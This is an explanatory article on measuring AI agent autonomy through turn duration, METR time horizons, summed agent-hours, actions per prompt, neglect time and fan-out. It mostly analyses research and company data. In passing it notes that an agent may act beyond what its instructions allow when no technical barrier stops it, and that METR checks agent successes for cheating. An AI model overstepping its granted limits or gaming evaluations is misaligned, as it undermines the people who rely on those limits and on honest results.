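# Measuring the Autonomy of AI Agents: Why Duration Falls Short and What Else Can Be Measured

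## What does it mean to call an AI agent autonomous?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, querying a database or sending messages. In most current agents, a large language model chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out. An agent's autonomy is the degree to which it operates independently of human direction and oversight. Companies and researchers often report autonomy as a duration or a count. An agent that works for an hour before a person steps in is then treated as more autonomous than one that works for a minute. Researchers have also adapted the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, counted the decisions an agent makes, listed its permissions, and looked at how often it departs from its instructions or acquires resources such as money and computing power.

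Neither "agent" nor "autonomy" has an agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that the leading companies emphasise different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which makes autonomy part of what an agent is. Anthropic's definition is based on the model's control over its own process and its use of tools. *Agentic AI* (2026), by the French data-protection authority CNIL, cites an OECD report that lists around ten rival definitions. *Defining AI Agents* treats being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. A system can therefore be a strong agent in most respects and still have little autonomy. A definition based simply on tool use is practical because tool use shows up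 in a provider's records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adopted this definition to study millions of interactions with agents.

### A coding agent at work

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a programmer asks it to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The agent runs the project's tests, and three fail. It opens auth.ts and the test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent writes a one-line report and stops.

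Each action through a tool is a tool call, and this job took five: two test runs, two file reads and an edit. The programmer specified none of them. A turn lasts from when the agent starts on a prompt until it stops, asks something or is interrupted, and the elapsed time is its running time. The same documentation instead counts each cycle of model output and tool results as a turn, which makes this job four turns. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code uses the longer sense, as do studies of running time. On a bigger job, the agent can start subagents, which are further agents that each do part of the work and send back a summary.

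How much the programmer has to do during the turn depends on a setting. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent in Manual mode asks before it edits a file or runs a command, so three of the five calls would wait for approval. If the programmer had approved the test command in advance, only one would. In Auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews most calls and blocks the risky ones, so the repair could go from the prompt to the final report without human involvement. Settings that let an agent act without asking a person each time are called auto-approve. In any mode, the programmer can stop the agent with a keystroke or type a correction that it reads before its next step. These are interventions, which are actions a person takes to redirect, correct, stop or take over from a working agent.

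### Four senses of autonomy

Autonomy in AI usually means independence from intervention. Lassiter and Bent define it as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places an agent that pauses often for approval at the low end and one that decides and executes on its own at the high end. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead define autonomy as the extent to which developers *design* an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they allow the user to be another AI. By their definition, a subagent that keeps checking back with the agent that started it has little autonomy, even if no human has looked at the work all day.

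An agent can act independently and still have little to decide. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large numbers of calculations without supervision. It is highly autonomous by their definition, though it has almost no choices to make. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but asks its user for feedback before going on. This second agent is less autonomous, even though it can do far more.

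Someone who finds that verdict odd is probably thinking of autonomy in a second sense, as discretion over what to do and how to do it. Anthropic's study includes this discretion in its working definition. An agent with minimal autonomy does exactly what a human explicitly requests, while one with high autonomy makes its own decisions with little or no human involvement. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "weak autonomy" for a limited form of this discretion, the ability to choose one's own means to goals that come from outside. The agent that repaired auth.ts had weak autonomy, since it chose which files to open and what to change after the programmer had chosen the goal.

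*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses a third sense, in which an agent is autonomous only if nobody retains authority over its behaviour. The paper represents delegation as a graph, with an arrow to an agent from each party that directs it and can still overrule it. An autonomous agent has no such incoming arrows. Autonomy in this sense is either present or absent, and Claude Code lacks it in every permission mode because its user can always stop it. An agent whose owner can revoke its goals is a delegate, however long it works alone. If one agent builds another and then gives up all authority over it, the new agent is autonomous from its first step, whatever its goals are and wherever they came from.

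Philosophers usually mean something different by autonomy. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2025) describes being autonomous as governing oneself by considerations and desires that are one's own and not simply imposed by others. For Kant this meant giving oneself the moral law. Later theories tend to require both competency, meaning rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning the ability to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. The engineering counterpart is "strong autonomy", the ability to set and revise one's own goals and values. Some computer scientists have wanted to define an autonomous machine as one that generates its own goals. That definition conflicts with the authority sense of autonomy, under which an agent may generate all its own goals and still be a delegate.

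Authenticity is hard to establish even in people. Critics of the endorsement theory point out that manipulation may produce both a person's desire and their considered approval of it. The same worry would apply to a language model, whose dispositions come from training, and it is difficult to see what log entry could resolve it.

### What an agent could do, may do and does

Even in the narrow sense of independence from intervention, autonomy can mean three different quantities. Capability is what an agent could do alone, granted autonomy is what the people responsible for it allow it to do alone, and exercised autonomy is what it actually does alone. Philosophers make similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Joel Feinberg listed four meanings of "autonomy", three of which are similar to these: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing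 so, and a set of rights over oneself. The fourth is a personal ideal.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency (being able to look after oneself) from self-directedness (being free of outside control). Neither implies the other. Machines can often do more by themselves than they are allowed to do. The paper's example is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers micromanaged from Earth because failure would have been very expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The reverse, which they call over-trust, is letting a machine run freely in a situation beyond its competence.

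Companies now make the same separation for AI agents. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems at ExxonMobil, which rates each agent on two five-step scales, one for what it can do and one for what it may do. The first system finds gaps in the data from drilling sensors, works out the cause from job logs and launches a job to fill them. The company rates its capability at the fourth step, since it can plan and finish open-ended work from a goal. Its permission is set at the third step, where a supervisor approves consequential actions, because a badly judged repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The second system helps oil-field engineers who have some 20,000 field reports to review each year. It has third-step capability but may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. These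 ratings are the company's own judgements of its own systems, and Zheng and colleagues leave to future work whether different reviewers would agree on them. The separation does not depend on the exact ratings, since ExxonMobil could restrict the data system to giving advice without changing its capability.

Permission also varies with the setting. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, observes that being able to administer medication does not authorise a machine to do so in a clinic. A software agent's permissions can be written in its instructions or enforced by a technical barrier, and the two may not match. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a language model instructed to act as a research analyst. The instructions steer its behaviour but do not enforce a limit, so if the model has the tools, it may still be able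 to construct an order and request its execution. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners based on interviews and a survey, recommends for a related reason that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what its user actually asked for.

An agent can exercise less autonomy than people grant it, as when an agent on auto-approve still stops to ask which of two designs its user prefers. It can also exercise more than it was granted, if it does something its instructions forbid and no barrier prevents it. And it can exercise less than it is capable of handling. Anthropic's study concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". That conclusion rests partly on comparing how long tasks would take a human with how long agents actually ran, though Anthropic warns that the two figures are not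 directly comparable.

### Why exercised autonomy has no single owner

The study's central lesson is that the autonomy agents exercise is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Claude Code limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The product also limited autonomy, because its default at the time was to require approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Some of that rise may reflect growing trust, and some may come from users changing a setting they never liked.

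In recent versions of Claude Code, the default mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor has changed to Auto. A user who never changes the settings will now approve far fewer actions than before, even with the same model. A measurement of exercised autonomy therefore describes a deployment with particular users and settings over a particular period, not the model alone.

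Anthropic's evidence comes from one company, and its Claude Code data come overwhelmingly from programming, where people can test an agent's output before relying on it. The balance between the three influences could be quite different in law or medicine. But the idea that autonomy depends on more than the machine is older than language models. Bradshaw and colleagues described autonomy as a characterisation of how the machine, the work and the situation interact. Drawing on a report by the US Defense Science Board, they listed among their myths the idea that autonomy is a "widget", a discrete component that a machine either has or lacks.

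### Who wants a figure, and why duration became the usual one

Forecasters want to know how fast AI's capability to work unaided is growing. The best-known estimate, from the research group METR, is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a human.

Developers also need capability figures to decide on safeguards before release. Feng and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which associated even "low-level autonomous capabilities" with significantly higher risk. After release, developers need to know what people are letting the agent do, which they cannot learn from laboratory tests.

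A company that buys or deploys an agent mainly needs to decide what to allow it to do. Zheng and colleagues argue that an agent should not have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", which other developers and other agents could use to predict what kind of behaviour to expect.

Courts have to assign liability for a particular event. Some philosophical views connect autonomy to legal responsibility, though Bradshaw and colleagues insist that only people are held responsible for what machines do. Either way, a court would want to know what the operator had authorised and what the agent decided for itself. Ordinary intuitions about blame may depend on similar facts. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) investigates these intuitions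 with scenarios that vary an AI's freedom from outside control and its role in generating its own goals and means.

Regulators need definitions they can base rules on. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares existing definitions of agents to inform policymaking. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that imprecise legal definitions lead to rules that cannot govern what makes up an agent's autonomy in practice, such as its system prompt (the standing instructions it runs under), its permissions, and the code that coordinates its work.

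These groups need different quantities, but the one they are most likely to see is a duration. The main reason is that durations are easy to collect. Claude Code's maker can calculate the length of millions of turns from their start and end times, without anyone reading what the agent did. Measuring duration also doesn't require a definition of autonomy. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study from a software vendor, explicitly declines to propose one and sorts agents by the length of their turns and the amount of human involvement. A duration is also easy to understand, since forty minutes means the same to a programmer and a judge. Finally, duration was already part of how robotics defined autonomy. A common definition in that field, and the one Feng and colleagues start from, is the ability to operate without a human operator "for a protracted period of time".

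## What does an agent's running time measure?

Running time has advantages as a measure of autonomy beyond being easy to collect. Two people who use the same log and the same definition of a turn will get the same answer. Most alternatives need a person or machine to judge whether a choice was important or an action broke an instruction, and those judgments can be wrong. For instance, when Anthropic had a model label tool calls for human involvement, the model sometimes marked a human as involved when none was. Duration also records what people do rather than what they say about their trust in agents. The user of a coding agent can stop it at any moment, so during a 40-minute turn the user either chose not to stop it or wasn't watching. Either way, a longer turn gives a mistake more time to spread before a person notices it.

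Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also treats running time as important. OpenAI set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. In April 2026 an interviewer for the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* asked Pachocki how the company would recognise the intern. According to the transcript in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he distinguishes an intern from a full researcher by "the span of time the system can work autonomously" and by how specific its task has to be. An intern could try out a particular technical idea, but Pachocki did not expect a system in 2026 that could act on an instruction as broad as "go improve model capability". The second criterion concerns how much the system can decide for itself, so one that worked for a week on a tightly specified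 job would presumably still be an intern.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached the intern goal. It described the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those days are a human's working time, and the system may have run for much less. A duration quoted for an agent may be the elapsed time while it works, the combined running time of many agents, or the time a human would need for the same task. These can differ by a factor of thousands.

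### How long Claude Code works before it stops

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic used data from Claude Code and from its public API, which other businesses use to build their own agents on Claude models. The API data covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so it analysed a sample of 998,481 tool calls one at a time. In Claude Code, it could follow whole sessions. The duration results all come from interactive Claude Code sessions, because a single tool call doesn't show how long a turn lasted.

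The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and over several months the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable too. The growth Anthropic reported was in the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. This rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It declined somewhat from mid-January, and Anthropic elsewhere gives the figure as about 42 minutes.

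Anthropic focused on these very long turns because they show the most ambitious uses of the product and so may indicate where autonomy is heading. That seems sensible for a forecast. But the typical turn hardly changed, so the increase doesn't mean that agents in general now work alone for twice as long as they did in October 2025.

A high percentile can also move when no user has changed their behaviour. Suppose an agent has a million turns in a month, and 1,000 of them last more than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then 45 minutes. If new users add another million turns, all of them short, the 99.9th percentile drops to the length that 2,000 turns exceed, because 0.1% of the total is now 2,000 turns. Anthropic suspects that something like this contributed to the decline, because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. It also suggests that people came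 back from the holidays with more tightly defined work projects.

The rise is harder to explain. Anthropic points out that it was smooth across model releases, whereas a rise due only to capability should have jumped with each new model. The company therefore thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. This argument has some force, but a better model doesn't have to cause a jump, because users may take weeks to discover what it can do. The newsletter Latent Space described the same curve as rebounding when the model Opus 4.6 was released, which would suggest a larger role for capability.

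Anthropic itself calls turn duration "an imperfect proxy for autonomy". More capable models may do the same work faster, but users may also be giving them harder work that takes longer, and the study could measure only the net effect on duration. The figures also cover only a few months of one product.

### What makes a turn long

For a single agent that takes one step at a time, running time is roughly the sum

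T = (g₁/s + w₁) + (g₂/s + w₂) + … + (gₙ/s + wₙ)

Here n is the number of steps before the turn ends, g is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model generates at each step, s is the model's speed in tokens per second, and w is the time spent at each step waiting for something else, such as a test suite. More work usually means more steps or more text per step, and so a longer turn. But s and w can change a great deal while the work stays the same.

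Speed is the simplest case. Anthropic sells a Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times faster than regular Opus 4.6. If an agent spends a 45-minute turn entirely on generating text, the same turn in Fast Mode takes 45 ÷ 2.5 = 18 minutes. The measured duration falls by 60%, even though the agent makes the same choices with the same permissions and nobody steps in. That would more than cancel the rise Anthropic recorded between October and January. If the agent spent 15 of the 45 minutes waiting for tests, the faster turn would take 30 ÷ 2.5 + 15 = 27 minutes. An analyst therefore can't correct for a change in speed without knowing how much of each turn was spent waiting.

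Waiting can account for most of a turn. The agent that repaired auth.ts ran the project's tests twice. The job might take under a minute if each test run takes a second, but it takes over an hour if each takes half an hour, even though the agent makes the same five tool calls. Waiting for people is a worse problem for the measure, because it lengthens the turn when the agent is not free to act. If the clock keeps running while an agent waits for its user to approve a command, and the user goes to lunch for an hour, the turn becomes an hour longer. Anyone who reports running time should say whether it includes such pauses.

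Retries also lengthen turns. An agent that needs twelve attempts to fix a bug runs longer than one that fixes it on the first attempt, but most people would not call the first agent more autonomous. Anthropic's classifier attributed 17% of user interruptions of Claude Code to the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much. The agent may therefore have been stuck during some of the longest turns without anyone noticing.

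Parallel subagents have the opposite effect, shortening the running time without reducing the amount of unsupervised work. Five subagents that each need ten minutes take 50 minutes if they run one after another, but only ten if they run at the same time. A product that starts to use parallel subagents could therefore show shorter turns even as its users hand over more work.

Of the causes of longer running times, an agent's willingness to stop is the most closely connected to autonomy. If two equally capable agents are given the same job, one might stop after five minutes to ask which of two designs its user prefers, while the other picks a design and works for 40 minutes. The second agent runs longer because it acts more independently. Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. Another 12% were to ask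 for missing credentials or access, which may have more to do with the agent's permissions than with any reluctance to continue.

Running time is most useful for comparisons in which everything else stays fixed. If the same model does the same tasks at the same speed, and only the instruction about when to ask for help changes, a longer turn probably means more autonomy. Such a comparison is rarely possible with records from a commercial product, because the models, users and tasks all change from month to month.

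### When many agents run at once

When several agents work at once, their running time can be reported as the time that passed or as the sum of the time each agent used. OpenAI reported the sum for its own research organisation, which in mid-August 2026 used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, where a workday is eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the total human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the time of subagents.

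A total of 24 agent-hours, or three agent-workdays, could come from three agents running side by side for eight hours, one agent running around the clock, or 24 agents running for an hour each. It is easy to misread this total as one agent working alone for three days. The longest time anyone left an agent alone can't be determined from the total, since it could be one hour or 24.

The figure is also an average over researchers whose usage varies widely. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent output a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, so a minority of heavy users may account for much of the total. OpenAI says that its data cover most but not all usage, and that "researcher" includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

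OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) has a more extreme example from the whole company. By June 2026, employees at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of turns a day with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. That requires an average of more than 2.5 agents per person running around the clock, or considerably more if they ran only during working hours.

Summed time is still useful as a rough measure of how much machine activity people have to supervise. A researcher who watched one day's 24.8 agent-hours in real time, one agent after another, would need just over three working days.

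The gap between clock time and summed time can be far wider than this. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If every agent ran for the full 88 hours, their summed time was 880,000 hours, or about a century. The true total could be far lower, since agents may have started late or finished early. Neither the clock time nor the summed time measures how long any one agent worked without direction from a person or another agent.

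### METR's time horizon

METR's durations are a third kind, based on human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method, which starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or the times people took when checking the tasks for quality.

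The agent being tested then attempts each task six times, with tools and with limits on time and tokens. METR's reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that goes from likely success on short tasks to likely failure on long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent completes it. METR fits the parameters h and β to the agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer.

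Suppose that the fit for some agent gives h = 4 hours and β = 0.69. Since 0.69 is roughly the natural logarithm of 2, every doubling of the task's length halves the agent's odds of success:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

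This agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. In general, the 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/β), where 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4.

The 80% horizon is not independent of the 50% horizon, because the same two parameters determine both. One of the main authors at METR warns in a post about the method's limits that an improvement on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. If the agent in the table starts to solve more of the 16-hour tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter. A new fit with h = 5 hours and β = 0.5 would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, down from an hour, even if the agent did no worse on any short task.

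An agent with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can still succeed every time on some tasks of about that length and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

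### Why the horizon is not time spent working alone

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, with human time as the unit. METR states on its page that the horizon is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write working code in one go. METR doesn't report their exact running times, which vary greatly with the model's hosting company and the set-up. In a 2025 talk at the AI Engineer conference, Joel Becker of METR suggested treating the agent's working time as approximately zero for this purpose. Becker added that when agents succeed, they tend to do the successful part of the work fairly early in the run.

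A task also isn't long in METR's sense just because an agent spends a long time on it. An agent could run for days solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems without demonstrating a horizon of more than an hour, because a different person could have solved each problem. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

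A more basic reason the horizon can't measure autonomy is that every agent in METR's tests works with the same independence. The agent has no human to consult, and nobody corrects it along the way, so the results differ only in how much each agent can achieve. METR acknowledges that this makes very long horizons ambiguous. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works without guidance, and no task in the suite could show which.

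Anthropic's comparison of the two kinds of duration doesn't establish that agents are capable of more autonomy than people give them, though they may well be. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The first number is nearly seven times the second, but it measures human working time, while the second measures the agent's running time. An agent that worked seven times as fast as METR's human testers would finish a task of 4 hours 49 minutes in about 41 minutes, so a difference in speed could explain the gap.

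### How precise the horizon is

The figure of 4 hours 49 minutes is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the METR author did not know whether the true value was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, repeating the analysis many times on random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varies. The error used to be about a factor of two in each direction. It grew as models began to solve most of the tasks, because there were too few long tasks left to show where the models begin to fail.

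The human times add uncertainty that these intervals leave out. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating each task's human time as exactly known, the intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. METR also ignores failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler took those failures into account, the horizons rose by 28–47%. The time that horizons take to double was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have assigned its better testers to the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

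Tenfold increases in the horizon may not always represent equal progress either. The logistic formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption and estimated the relationship directly from the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

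By spring 2026 the best models were also nearing the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails.

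METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. At 40 hours, that is two and a half times the old ceiling. Faisal gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which would multiply the horizon by about ten in a year. METR's original long-run trend was a doubling every six to seven months, which multiplies the horizon by between three and four in a year.

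### Horizons outside METR's tests

A horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. When METR repeated its method in other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics. Horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at identifying what was on the screen. The METR author estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

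In its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results make it risky to assume that a model with a week-long horizon in software could handle a week of ordinary work.

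Companies have begun to estimate how long the work they give to agents would take a person. OpenAI had a language model read a sample of Codex transcripts and make this estimate for each request. By May 2026, 25.6% of the individual users in the sample had made at least one request that the model judged would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI advises treating these estimates as directional only. They also do not measure whether the agent completed the work or how long it ran.

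Success rates inside companies look much worse than METR's results would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated 80% horizons on METR's scale from models' scores on a general capability index, and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Because Naam extrapolated the horizons from the index, some of the gap may come from the conversion. The gap may also exist because some real requests are impossible, a possibility Naam discusses. If one in five of the jobs that employees give an agent cannot be done as stated, its 80% horizon will be close to zero however capable it is.

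Still, other figures from OpenAI support the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same slope as the agent in the table above, the logistic formula would predict success on about 93% of three-hour tasks. We shouldn't expect the two percentages to match, because the 46% covers messier work and may include weaker models. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result rather than just whether it passes an automatic test.

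Human help also accounts for some of the successes on long tasks. OpenAI found that, during the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. When an agent and a researcher finish a six-hour task together, the duration doesn't show how much of the work the agent did on its own.

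## What do steps without human intervention measure?

Counting an agent's steps avoids some of the problems with timing it. If Claude Code runs in Fast Mode, or a test suite takes twice as long as usual, the number of tool calls stays the same. The simplest measure is actions per prompt, the average number of tool calls an agent makes after each user instruction. Other measures track how often a person intervenes, such as the number of interventions per session. The unaided completion rate is the share of tasks the agent finishes successfully without any intervention. For robots and vehicles, engineers more often report the average time or distance between interventions.

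### Actions per prompt

The number of actions depends on how an agent's tools divide up the work. The agent that repaired auth.ts made five tool calls, one of which was an edit. If that edit changed five lines, an agent whose tool could change only one line at a time would have needed five edits, or nine calls in total. The number of steps without intervention would rise by 80%, even though the repaired file would be identical and the programmer would have handed over the same work. In Manual mode, the programmer would also have to approve seven calls instead of three, so the same job would seem both more autonomous and more closely supervised.

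Step counts are therefore most informative within one product whose tools stay the same. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. A prompt triggered about ten actions on average, and occasionally more than 100.

The average varied with the user's expertise. A model rated expertise from the transcript on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

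Much of that gap seems to come from differences in the work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

Even the remaining difference doesn't necessarily mean that experts give the agent more freedom. If an expert's prompt lists 12 specific changes, the agent might take 12 actions while making hardly any choices. Still, the number of actions is somewhat related to how much discretion the agent has. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when the agent made most of the decisions about what to do.

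### How long a person can ignore a robot

Roboticists developed a more careful measure because they wanted robots to save people's attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect tolerance, meaning how well it keeps performing as time passes since its user last paid attention to it. The designer chooses the lowest acceptable level of performance, and the neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below that level.

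Their example is a simple robot that has to cross a field of trees and rocks to reach a target. The user gives it a compass direction, and it drives that way until it meets an obstacle, where it stops and waits. If performance is the robot's speed toward the target, the neglect time ends when it stops. Adding more trees per acre shortens the neglect time, but making the field larger at the same density has no effect. Neglect time therefore depends on the environment as well as the robot.

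Neglect time is better than a raw step count because it includes a performance threshold. An agent on its twelfth failed attempt to fix a bug is still adding to its running time and step count, but its neglect time ended when it stopped making acceptable progress. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can make a robot safe to ignore for longer just by slowing it down, since it then takes longer to reach the next tree. A threshold set as a minimum speed towards the target prevents this, because a robot that is too slow fails from the start. If the job were to study the trees along the way, going slowly might be an improvement, so the threshold has to reflect what the user wants.

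Performance is hard to measure while the robot is still working, because it can be closing in on its target at full speed and heading into a dead end. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often noticed such problems before the robot detected them, and stepped in, so they describe two ways to measure neglect time. In the first, an experimenter puts the robot at a random spot with a random goal and times how long its performance stays above the threshold. In the second, the experimenter watches real use and measures the time from one instruction until performance drops below the threshold or the user gives another instruction. The second method captures problems that only a person can see, but its result also depends on the user. Someone who distrusts the robot will step in sooner, which shortens the robot's measured neglect time.

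### Fan-out

Neglect time also gives an estimate of how many robots one person can run, which roboticists call fan-out. Suppose that a robot needs IE minutes of its user's attention (IE stands for interaction effort) and can then work acceptably for NT minutes, its neglect time. The full cycle lasts IE + NT minutes, so the robot takes up this fraction of the user's time:

RAD = IE / (IE + NT)

RAD stands for robot attention demand. The user is free for the rest of the cycle and can spend that time on other robots. If all the robots have the same needs, the number that fit into one cycle is

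FO = 1 / RAD = (IE + NT) / IE = 1 + NT / IE

If each robot needs two minutes of interaction for every eight minutes of neglect time, it takes up 20% of the user's attention, and the fan-out is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. The user spends two minutes on each of the five robots and gets back to the first one just as its eight minutes run out. Doubling the neglect time to 16 minutes or halving the interaction time to one minute raises the fan-out to 9, because fan-out depends only on the ratio of the two times.

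The formula shows why a long unattended run may be worth less than it seems. A coding agent that works well for an hour and then leaves changes that take its user 40 minutes to review would have a fan-out of 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5. Another agent that works for only ten minutes at a time but needs two minutes of attention in between would have a fan-out of 12 ÷ 2 = 6. The first agent runs six times as long, but a person can manage fewer than half as many. Olsen and Goodrich make the same point with a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but the effort of writing the orders could outweigh the gain.

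The calculated fan-out is usually too high. A user has to remember what each robot is doing, so the interaction effort rises with each added robot. The task can also limit how many robots are useful, since a search for two targets has no use for a third robot. One way to measure fan-out directly is to give a user more robots than anyone could handle and count at intervals how many are performing above the threshold. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood then use the measured fan-out to calculate the interaction effort, which is hard to observe because much of it is thinking.

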